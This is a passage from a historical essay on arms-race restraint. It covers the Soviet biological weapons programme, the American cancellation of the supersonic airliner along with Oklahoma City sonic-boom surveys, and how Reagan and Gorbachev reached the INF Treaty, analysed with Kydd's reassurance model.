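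Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

### Why Moscow went ahead

Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), gives the simplest explanation. He and his colleagues did not believe Nixon, and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The memoir is useful evidence of what people inside the Soviet programme thought, but weaker evidence of why the leadership expanded it, because Alibek joined only in 1975. His superiors also had a reason to encourage this distrust, since it let doctors and biologists see their work as defence.

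American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet programme. In *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise describes how the FBI and the Army used a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to pass misleading documents about nerve gas to Soviet military intelligence, hoping to draw Soviet scientists into expensive and useless research. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that same year that the FBI had also told Moscow, through other double agents, that the United States was keeping a secret biological weapons programme after 1969. If he is right, one part of the American government was undermining the president's renunciation. The extent of the biological deception and its effect in Moscow remain disputed, because the most important files are still secret. The Soviet programme was already decades old, so the deception cannot have started it, but it could have helped the people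 who wanted to expand it.

The Soviet advocates of a biological weapons programme had their own reasons for wanting one. Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose hostility to genetics held back Soviet biology until the mid-1960s. According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who helped to run the new programme, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that modern biology had military uses. The army would gain better weapons, and biologists would gain money, equipment and a chance to catch up with the West. These reasons applied whether or not the Americans were cheating, although an American threat would have made the request easier to approve.

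A secret programme also avoided the main drawback Meselson had identified, that American weapons, being publicly known, might encourage other countries to build their own. By signing the Convention and hiding its weapons, the Soviet Union could discourage others from building them while keeping its own. Hidden weapons could not deter an enemy who did not know about them, though. This is a guess about Soviet reasoning, but it explains why the argument that convinced Nixon need not have convinced Brezhnev, even though both had nuclear weapons.

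### A sacrifice that proved little

Nixon's decision was poor reassurance by Kydd's test, because the Americans thought biological weapons nearly worthless to a nuclear power. If Soviet leaders agreed, they could learn nothing about American intentions from the decision, since even a hostile United States would have made it. If they thought the weapons valuable, they had good reason to suspect a trick, and inspectors could have helped by showing that the weapons were really gone.

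The United States kept to its renunciation even after it publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. The Reagan administration spent more on biological defence and later resumed making chemical weapons, but it did not go back to biological ones. Its successors did not do so either when they learned how large the Soviet programme had been. The policy survived because it rested on a judgement about the weapons themselves rather than on trust. The American aim was still security through nuclear deterrence, so in Nye's terms the renunciation was closer to simple learning than to complex learning.

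The case therefore supports unilateral restraint only when a country would be better off without the weapon regardless of what its rival does. It gives little reason to expect the rival to show the same restraint. Assurances that a rival found credible came later, under Gorbachev, and were accompanied by inspections.

In December 1991 Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He found disused or converted buildings and concluded that the programme had ended long before. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that the Americans had a weapons programme. The Soviet Union collapsed within weeks. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the offensive work had continued after the Convention, and in April he ordered it to stop. The Defence Ministry never opened its main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders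 could not confirm that it had stopped the work.

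## The American withdrawal from the race for a supersonic airliner

Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought they added little to the country's strength, but he still wanted a supersonic airliner when Congress stopped paying for its development sixteen months later, in March 1971. The United States had spent nearly a billion dollars on designing one since 1963. Britain and France were building the Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144. Congress ended the funding although both foreign aircraft had already flown and neither rival had promised to stop. The prizes were prestige, jobs and export sales, so losing the race would not have put the country in danger.

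### Kennedy's answer to the Concorde

Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had been lobbying for an American supersonic transport (SST) since early 1961. Britain and France gave him his best argument when they announced the Concorde in November 1962. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how he warned President Kennedy that, without its own SST, the country would lose its leadership in civil aviation and over 50,000 jobs, that it might come to depend on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft, and that a president might one day fly in a foreign plane. Halaby recalled that Kennedy took the matter personally and wanted to beat the French president, Charles de Gaulle.

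Others in the government were less excited. The diplomat George Kennan cabled that flying to Paris in two hours instead of six was a "matter of supreme unimportance". An editorial note by the U.S. Department of State shows that the department favoured a safe and profitable aircraft and advised against rushing just to "win".

On 4 June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced an order for six Concordes. The next day Kennedy told graduates of the Air Force Academy that the government would help to build a better aircraft. Time noticed that this passage was missing from the text issued beforehand. In *Remarks at Colorado Springs to the Graduating Class*, Kennedy (1963) spoke of keeping a lead that the country had held since the Second World War, but said "we shall not go further" if the early design work did not produce a safe, fast aircraft that airlines could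 run at a profit.

Kennedy wanted the government to pay 75 per cent of the cost and the manufacturers 25. The manufacturers objected, and Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, two financiers whom he asked to review the question, recommended 90 and 10 instead. They also advised against tying the schedule to the Concorde's, because a better aircraft that arrived two or three years later could still win most of the market. If they were right, the United States had little reason to race. Stafford and Trager assume that the whole gain comes with the last breakthrough, but airlines go on buying aircraft for years, and a good aircraft that arrives later can outsell the first.

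American officials kept changing their minds about the Concorde. In March 1965 the director of the CIA told a cabinet-level committee to be very sceptical of British and French forecasts, and Robert McNamara, its chairman, agreed. That autumn the FAA's new leaders gave the committee more favourable reports on the Concorde, and by November the committee was telling President Johnson that the aircraft could be a serious threat. Horwitch attributes the change partly to real worry and partly to the FAA's lobbying.

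The economist Stephen Enke, who ran a study group for McNamara, tried to slow the race by agreement. In January 1966 he flew to Paris and London to explore "time phasing", under which both programmes would slow in proportion. He found that the British expected to lose money but feared that France would keep them out of the Common Market if they withdrew. For the French, the Concorde was a matter of national pride. In 1965 the Americans had rejected a European proposal that, according to the French, would have divided the world market. No agreement to slow down followed Enke's trip.

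### The booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. People can hear this sonic boom across a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic route. Changing the flight path only moves the noise to different people, whereas the Army could satisfy some opponents of missile sites by moving the sites.

In 1964 the FAA tested how much noise from sonic booms Americans would put up with. It chose Oklahoma City, where one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing, and did not ask the city's elected officials. Slate (2014) reports that the Chamber of Commerce held a celebratory dinner, and that residents made 655 complaints in the first week.

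From February to July, aircraft produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day. The strength of a boom is the extra air pressure it causes, measured in pounds per square foot (psf). *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported on interviews with almost 3,000 adults, who were each questioned three times.

| Period in 1964 | Median boom within 8 miles of the flight path | More than a little annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
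|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 37% | 91% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

By the end, 27 per cent felt they could not live with the booms. The true share was probably somewhat lower, because Borsky left out the 29 per cent of residents who thought it improper to complain, and they reported less annoyance than the rest.

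The booms grew louder over the months, so the table does not show whether people were annoyed by the loudness or had tired of hearing booms. Borsky separated these effects by comparing neighbourhoods that had heard equally loud booms at different times. About 38 per cent of people in each were annoyed, which suggests that loudness mattered more than time. This counted against the SST, which later became a much louder aircraft than the one the flights simulated. The tests also included no booms at night.

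About a third of residents told the interviewers that an American SST was absolutely necessary. The interviewers then told everyone else that the British, French and Russians were already building one, and asked what they would think if those countries had it. About 60 per cent now called an American one absolutely necessary. This may be 60 per cent of all residents or only of those asked again, but either way many people changed their answers after hearing about the rivals. Some may have done so out of politeness, because the second question came straight after the first and rather invited a different reply.

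At the end of the study, 92 per cent of people who thought both the SST and the local booms necessary could accept the booms, against 57 per cent of those who thought neither necessary. Borsky concluded that a better information campaign could reduce opposition. But the noise also changed opinions. Among those who had called the SST absolutely necessary, the share who thought the local booms necessary fell from about three-quarters to 55 per cent as the booms got louder.

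### The campaigners and the experts

At the end of 1966 the FAA picked Boeing to build the aircraft and General Electric to build the engines, according to Downs's 1967 radio talk, *The Revolutionary Prospects of Supersonic Transportation*. Boeing had designed wings that swung back in flight, but the machinery proved too heavy. The FAA then accepted a larger aircraft with a louder boom, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s case history by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The aircraft's weight reached 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and its expected boom was 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 while accelerating.

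In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist who had worked for Vannevar Bush during the Second World War, and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. An article by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert, had interested Shurcliff in the issue. He ran the league from home in the evenings and at weekends. It had only about 4,000 members, but newspapers widely reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes, and his handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies.

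President Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme when he took office in 1969. For one, panels from a committee of officials reported that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable, and that the aircraft might not compete with slower ones. Another of the committee's panels concluded that the foreign threat "was not materializing", because the Concorde was noisy, had a short range and was expensive to run. For the other review, outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government end its support.

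Nixon went ahead anyway in September, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. By then, Primack and von Hippel point out, all three dangers Kennedy had listed in 1963 as grounds for changing or ending the programme had become real: technical failure, poor economics and unbearable noise. But Kennedy had left the decision to stop with the executive branch, which still wanted the aircraft.

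The government also kept Garwin's report secret. The executive director of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued for its release and won an appeal in April 1971, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). The White House released the report that August, five months after the main votes. Congress could still have learned its conclusions before voting, because Garwin had testified against the SST in 1970.

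### The votes in Congress

In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to end funding for the SST, but House and Senate negotiators restored it. A Senate filibuster then held up the whole transport budget. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023) and the centre's other notes, Congress eventually funded the transport department through a stopgap law that expired on 31 March 1971. The two chambers also agreed to vote on the SST separately, so its supporters could no longer protect it inside a larger bill.

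Unions and manufacturers worked together to save the American supersonic airliner programme. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, backed it strongly, and Senate Republican leader Hugh Scott said it involved some 53,000 jobs. Opponents talked about the cost. In the Congressional Record for 17 March 1971, Representative Brooks warned that the public would get its money back through royalties only if the aircraft met certain specifications, such as titanium construction.

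The House voted 215 to 204 against the SST on 18 March, reversing its decision of the year before, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. Six days later the Senate also voted against it, by 51 to 46. The result would have gone the other way if three senators had changed sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reports that Nixon lobbied undecided senators until the vote.

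After the Senate vote, the Boeing executive in charge said the company was out of the SST programme. Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers according to Time, or 7,500 according to HistoryLink. It also broke up its design team and closed the factory. In May the programme's supporters briefly revived it, winning a House vote by 201 to 195, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*. A week later the Senate rejected the funding by 58 to 37, a much wider margin than in March. By then, Boeing would have had to rebuild much of its workforce, design team and factory to restart the programme.

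### The race or the price

Horwitch calls foreign rivalry the programme's shield, because its supporters could point to the Concorde whenever their other arguments failed. He thinks this was perhaps the first time that prestige and rivalry were not enough to save an American project of this kind. The Concorde and the Tu-144 had been flying for about two years, so Congress had little reason to doubt that the race was real, but it had become doubtful whether either aircraft would sell. In terms of the payoff example, the value of a lone lead had fallen, and an actor can then stop without trusting its rival.

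The price had also risen, and objections to the aircraft's cost are hard to separate from objections to its noise. David Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the sonic boom was the key to the opponents' victory. By 1971, though, Nixon's government had promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. This answered the complaint about noise but made the aircraft harder to sell. Enke's group had warned in 1965 that the American SST needed a large market, and that limits on its routes would hurt it more than they would hurt the smaller Concorde. Opposition to the boom could therefore weaken support for the programme even among members of Congress who cared only about money.

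A new rule may also have contributed to the House's reversal. It let members demand a public record of votes on amendments, which made it harder to support an unpopular aircraft quietly. Most members still cared about the aircraft industry, and later in 1971 Congress narrowly approved loan guarantees for Lockheed, which was building a subsonic airliner. Nixon's aim did not change. Most of the evidence suggests that Congress also kept its aims of jobs and exports but rejected an expensive way of pursuing them, which in Nye's terms is simple learning.

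### What became of the rivals

Pan American gave up its Concorde options in January 1973. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only fourteen flew for airlines, all with British Airways and Air France, and the British and French governments never recovered the cost of developing it. Its last passenger flights were in 2003. The Tu-144 did worse than Concorde. One crashed at the Paris air show in June 1973, and the type carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. The United States did not lose its lead in civil aviation, as Halaby had feared it would. Europe later became a serious competitor with Airbus's subsonic airliners.

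The sceptics' forecast was right, partly because of American policy. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed routes across the country to the Concorde. Fuel prices also rose sharply that winter. An American supersonic airliner would have faced both problems and been even heavier, so it probably would not have done much better than the Concorde.

The ban lasted more than fifty years, but the American ambition to lead in supersonic flight remained. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", directing the FAA to repeal the ban by that December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency's proposal, published in July 2026, would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 psf, about a tenth of what most Oklahoma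 City residents heard in the quietest phase of the test. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) explains that a pilot can meet this limit by choosing a speed and altitude at which the air bends the shock wave back upwards. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique with a test aircraft in February 2025.

The FAA hopes to finish this rule, and others on take-off and landing noise, by the middle of 2027. In March 2026 the House passed a bill to require the change, and the bill was still before the Senate that summer. Booms like those of 1964 are still unacceptable under the proposal, but engineers now think they can avoid them. Restraint that came from dislike of a technology's side effects can end once somebody removes those effects. It is unclear whether airlines can make money from the quieter aircraft, and the Concorde's record is not encouraging.

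## Reagan, Gorbachev and the reversal of the 1980s

In the nuclear arms race of the 1980s, the leaders themselves changed course, whereas Congress had ended the supersonic airliner against the president's wishes. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range missiles, and a year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. Of all the historical cases, this one looks most like a change of aims by the leaders, but the two men changed in different ways and for different reasons.

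### The freeze movement

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Support spread quickly once Reagan took office and began a large military build-up. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support the freeze, and that November voters in eight states approved freeze resolutions. In polls, about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze that both countries observed. Support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose the Soviet Union could cheat, so most supporters wanted to stop the race but still did not trust the Soviet Union.

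The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate did not pass it. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The freeze movement lacked the influence over the budget that had helped Senator Borah's campaign sway President Harding in 1921, when Congress might have refused to pay for the battleships.

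The nuclear freeze movement affected how Reagan talked. In a radio address in April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he told the protesters that he was with them. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed governments towards arms control. Some of his evidence comes from officials who saw the freeze as a threat to new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, makes the narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure helped bring Reagan's government to the negotiating table. Talks on long-range weapons opened in Geneva in June 1982. But negotiating committed Reagan to little, and the talks had produced no agreement when they broke down late in 1983.

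### Reagan at the end of 1983

That autumn was unusually tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. In 1990 a board of intelligence advisers told the president that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disputes this, arguing that Soviet leaders did not seriously expect an attack.

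On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, wrote that it "left me greatly depressed", but concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Gizmodo counts a second diary entry about the film, dated 18 November, in which Reagan called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it for his own purposes. His secretary of state, George Shultz, would appear on ABC straight after the broadcast, and the administration would argue that the film showed why existing policy was right.

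The same entry has better evidence of a change. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody had any such intention, without being soft on them. He and Shultz had talked about setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. He had begun to see the security dilemma that Acheson missed in 1949. He also described a briefing that day on plans for nuclear war as a "most sobering experience", but he didn't mention the NATO exercise or connect Soviet fear with the film. The diary is good evidence that by 18 November he believed the Soviets feared an attack, but it gives little evidence of what persuaded him.

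The film reached about 100 million viewers on 20 November, according to the notes published with Reagan's diary entry for that day. Both supporters and opponents of the freeze expected it to shift public opinion, and several research teams surveyed people before and after the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University found little change in political attitudes. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) found modest effects, which were larger on how much viewers thought about nuclear war than on the policies they favoured. Many viewers already thought a nuclear war would be terrible, and the film did not show whether more missiles or fewer would prevent one. Reagan reacted in much the same way. Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, has called it a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film.

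On 16 January 1984 Reagan took a new tone toward the Soviet Union in a speech. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding they had much in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of late 1983 changed his policy, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. Other evidence complicates her account. Reagan had talked privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for about two hours in February 1983, and in April he had written in his diary that he wanted to show the Soviets there was a better world if they proved by their deeds that they wanted to get along. He was also about to run for re-election, and he said in the speech that America's recovered strength made this a good time to negotiate.

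The clearest change in Reagan was in his beliefs about the Soviet Union. He already wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons before the film and the exercise, and he kept buying them afterwards. The scare may have made that wish more urgent.

### Gorbachev's advisers

Gorbachev became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985. His foreign policy, which he called "new thinking", was based on the idea that neither superpower could make itself safe by making the other less safe. People around him had been discussing such ideas for years. In a review of a history of the men behind the policy, Dufaud (2021) lists thirteen of them, including Georgi Arbatov, who ran an institute that studied the United States, and Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy aide. The history also describes rivalry between the party's International Department and the Foreign Ministry.

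One of the thirteen, Nikolai Inozemtsev, died in 1982, before Gorbachev took power. His influence came through IMEMO, the Soviet Academy's main institute for international affairs, which he had directed. According to the historian David Holloway, Gorbachev brought Alexander Yakovlev back from his post as ambassador to Canada to head IMEMO, and relied on Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister from July 1985. Holloway thinks these advisers helped define the direction of policy but did not determine it.

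The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel, who studied IMEMO closely, finds that the main ideas already existed there in early form in the 1960s. If he is right, the ideas alone cannot explain the change, because they existed for twenty years without much effect. Checkel argues that Soviet institutions kept specialists away from the leadership until a foreign policy crisis and a leader looking for new ideas gave them an opening.

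Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, traces part of the new Soviet strategy to liberal internationalists in the West. Arbatov, for instance, sat on the Swedish politician Olof Palme's commission, which argued in 1982 for "common security" between East and West. Risse-Kappen argues that theories based only on power or domestic politics cannot explain the specific content of the new Soviet policy or how the West responded.

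### From the test moratorium to Reykjavik

Gorbachev's first large gesture was to stop nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and to invite the United States to do the same. The United States refused, and American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and so gave up little by pausing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, until February 1987. In July 1986 he let American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Earlier Soviet governments had not been willing to concede this much to outsiders, but Reagan's government still would not join the moratorium.

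In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many American officials treated the offer as pure propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). Gorbachev did not know of Reagan's reaction and believed Washington had dismissed his plan.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts to their nuclear arsenals. The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defence. Gorbachev wanted to confine research on it to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan had insisted at a White House meeting on how to respond to Gorbachev that "the US does NOT give up SDI", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *National Security Planning Group minutes*. After Reykjavik, he said in the State Department's *National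 Security Decision Directive 260* that the two sides had narrowed their differences substantially, but that the Soviets had tied everything together in one package to kill SDI.

Politburo notes from 30 October show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research, as the National Security Archive points out, but it was too late for a deal. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan. He was also unable to turn his wish to abolish nuclear weapons into American policy, as the military opposed abolishing even ballistic missiles and produced huge estimates of what it would cost to do without them.

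### The INF Treaty

The agreement that followed covered missiles in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO replied with a plan to install 572 American missiles, and the first arrived in late 1983 despite very large protests. Each side could see its own move as a response to the other's. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, a study of the Soviet side, notes that Moscow decided on the SS-20 while Western governments were already discussing how to modernise their nuclear forces.

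In February 1987 Gorbachev "untied the package" by agreeing to negotiate on medium-range missiles without first settling the dispute over SDI. The Politburo's record of the discussion, published by the National Security Archive, shows little trust in Reagan. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Americans would pretend to want an agreement, blame the Soviet Union when there wasn't one, and use the time to develop SDI. He thought untying the package and cutting 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles would make the biggest impression on world opinion.

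So Gorbachev made his most important concession while he still believed that his rival was insincere. He probably did so partly because he had come to fear SDI less. Several Soviet scientists told him that SDI would be much cheaper to overwhelm than to build, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, publicly argued that month for dropping the link between arms cuts and limits on SDI.

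Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the summer of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories. Earlier Soviet governments had regarded such visits as spying. When Moscow agreed to them, some American agencies and companies realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings, and Washington scaled back its proposals.

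The Soviet Union also gave up the Oka, a new missile that its generals said could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (National Security Archive, 2019) lists this among the significant changes Moscow made to meet American demands. Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told Shultz at the Washington summit that his country had made "such a lopsided deal on INF" because it was in trouble.

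A year later, on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men, about a tenth, along with 10,000 tanks. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to take bridge-building equipment out of Eastern Europe. An army needs tanks and bridges to invade, so these cuts reduced the Soviet ability to attack much more than the ability to defend Soviet territory. According to a Hoover Institution chapter on new thinking, the choice was not inevitable, and Gorbachev had to overcome conservatives in his own circle and his own Communist training.

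### How a costly step can change a rival's mind

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar in 1962. Under his plan for "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", one side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on time whether or not the rival responds, and invites a concession in return. If the rival answers in kind, the next step is larger. Each country keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so a failed attempt does no great harm. Gorbachev's test moratorium had a similar form, although it went unanswered for eighteen months.

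Kydd's model of reassurance, which he applied to Gorbachev, suggests that small first concessions may not reassure a rival, because a hostile country may also make them to look friendly. In the model, two rivals meet twice, and neither knows whether the other is a safety-seeker or a gain-seeker. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model with money in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. If their payoffs are tripled to give whole numbers, a safety-seeker receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it competes against a rival that cooperates, 1 if both compete and 0 if it cooperates alone. A gain-seeker receives 3 if it competes against a rival that cooperates and 2 if both cooperate. Multiplying the first meeting's payoffs by a number α sets how much is at stake there compared with the second.

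Suppose each side sees one chance in three that the other is a safety-seeker, and that a cooperative first step will be convincing. The total expected payoffs are then:

| Stakes of the first meeting (α) | Safety-seeker cooperates first | Safety-seeker competes first | Gain-seeker cooperates first | Gain-seeker competes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
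| 4 | 5.67 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 7.67 |

A first cooperative step distinguishes a safety-seeker from a gain-seeker only at intermediate stakes, when the safety-seeker will take it and the gain-seeker won't. At low stakes both types do better by cooperating first, and at high stakes neither dares to. If t is the chance that the other side is a safety-seeker, and t is below one half, the stakes, α, must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) for the step to be informative. With t at one third, that range is 0.67 to 2. With t at one tenth, it is only 0.2 to 0.25. Kydd is right that some suitable step always exists, but very suspicious rivals would need remarkable luck or judgement to find it.

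Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for money at Purdue University. The signals worked roughly as Kydd predicted. Safety-seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. But when initial trust was low, pairs of safety-seekers still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are not heads of government, but their problem was much simpler than Reagan's, and many still missed the chance to cooperate.

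### What the Americans came to believe

The test moratorium convinced few American officials, as the theory would suggest. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States did. But it also removed American missiles that could strike the western Soviet Union within minutes, so a country seeking gains at its rivals' expense might have signed it too. The troop cuts were harder to reconcile with such aims, because a country that hoped to conquer Western Europe would have wanted to keep the tanks that were withdrawn with the troops.

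Reagan changed his view of the Soviet Union before the troop cuts. At the end of May 1988, a reporter in Moscow asked him whether he still considered it an evil empire, and he replied that he had been talking about another time. Soviet troops had started to leave Afghanistan two weeks earlier. The advisers to Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, were less easily persuaded. In January 1989, a month after Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over. He suspected that Gorbachev wanted to lull the West while the Soviet Union recovered.

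Scowcroft's suspicion points to a weakness in the theory, because a gain-seeker that has run out of money may have to make the sacrifice anyway. Britain had faced the same problem in 1919, when its naval restraint failed to impress the Americans. The better the Americans understood Soviet economic troubles, the less they could learn about Soviet intentions from the cuts.

Other researchers have looked for actions that a hostile government would avoid even if it were short of money. *Getting Your Message Across*, a 2021 dissertation on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that American policymakers believed Soviet signals when the leaders who sent them risked their own political position. Giving up the Oka over the generals' objections seems to have been such a risk. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be described as the growth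 of trust between the two sides. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on the years from 1985 to 1990, asks whether leaders on either side ever became confident of the other's intentions. Reagan and Scowcroft saw many of the same Soviet actions and interpreted them differently, so trust was at best uneven.

### Why the race ended

If economic decline explains the change, Soviet officials should have accepted cuts whatever they thought of Gorbachev's new thinking, because they all faced the same shortage of money. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) set out to test this in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They show that Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. The Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers in 1987, while the United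 States made more than eight million. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that a new round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it".

Brooks and Wohlforth's most useful evidence comes from men who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Dmitry Yazov, Gorbachev's defence minister, later joined the attempted coup against him. When asked in 1999 whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War, he answered "Absolutely", because it lacked the power to oppose so many rich countries. He also said that the military had supplied the data for the troop cuts. Igor Belousov, who ran the commission for military industry, told colleagues that the country needed a treaty on long-range weapons "like we need bread and water". Their testimony is credible because hardliners who wanted to blame Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had every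 reason to say that the country could have gone on competing.

It is weaker evidence that nobody could have chosen differently. Gorbachev had made Yazov defence minister in 1987, after a young West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square and gave Gorbachev an excuse to dismiss the previous minister. Officers who saw this had reason to keep quiet. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) accuses Brooks and Wohlforth of giving too much weight to material causes and too little to the new thinkers. He had traced the origins of the new thinkers' ideas in an earlier book. A review of that book, *Russia and the Idea of the West* (America, 2001), notes that much of the other literature concentrated on institutions and power. English thinks the old guard had no agreed plan to retreat and many Soviet leaders would have been content to muddle through.

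The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, reply that they considered retrenchment the most likely response to decline, not a certain one. English accepts that the Soviet Union was badly overextended and that Gorbachev found economic necessity the best argument for persuading conservatives. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that the new thinkers had ideals, and that ideas may explain particular decisions better than money does. The two sides still dispute how likely the alternatives were, and Brooks and Wohlforth complain that English never gives an estimate.

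Brooks and Wohlforth think Soviet leaders began to worry about economic decline in the late 1970s or early 1980s, only shortly before policy changed. Trachtenberg discusses this dating in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. If the leaders had understood the problem much earlier and kept racing, decline would explain less of the change in policy and Gorbachev's arrival would explain more. Some signs of change appeared before Gorbachev took power. Brezhnev lectured his commanders on spending in 1982, and the Politburo had already ruled out sending troops into Poland. But neither Brezhnev nor his two successors offered anything like the INF Treaty.

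Money also explains the treaty poorly, because medium-range missiles cost far less than tanks and troops, and destroying them saved little. Soviet decline explains the cuts of 1988 better. It gave Gorbachev a reason to look for a way out of the race, but it does not explain why he accepted inspectors or dropped his demand on SDI. Both choices fit Risse-Kappen's argument about the content of the new policy, since Western and Soviet scientists had been recommending such steps. They also fit Evangelista's account of scientists who reached a closed leadership.

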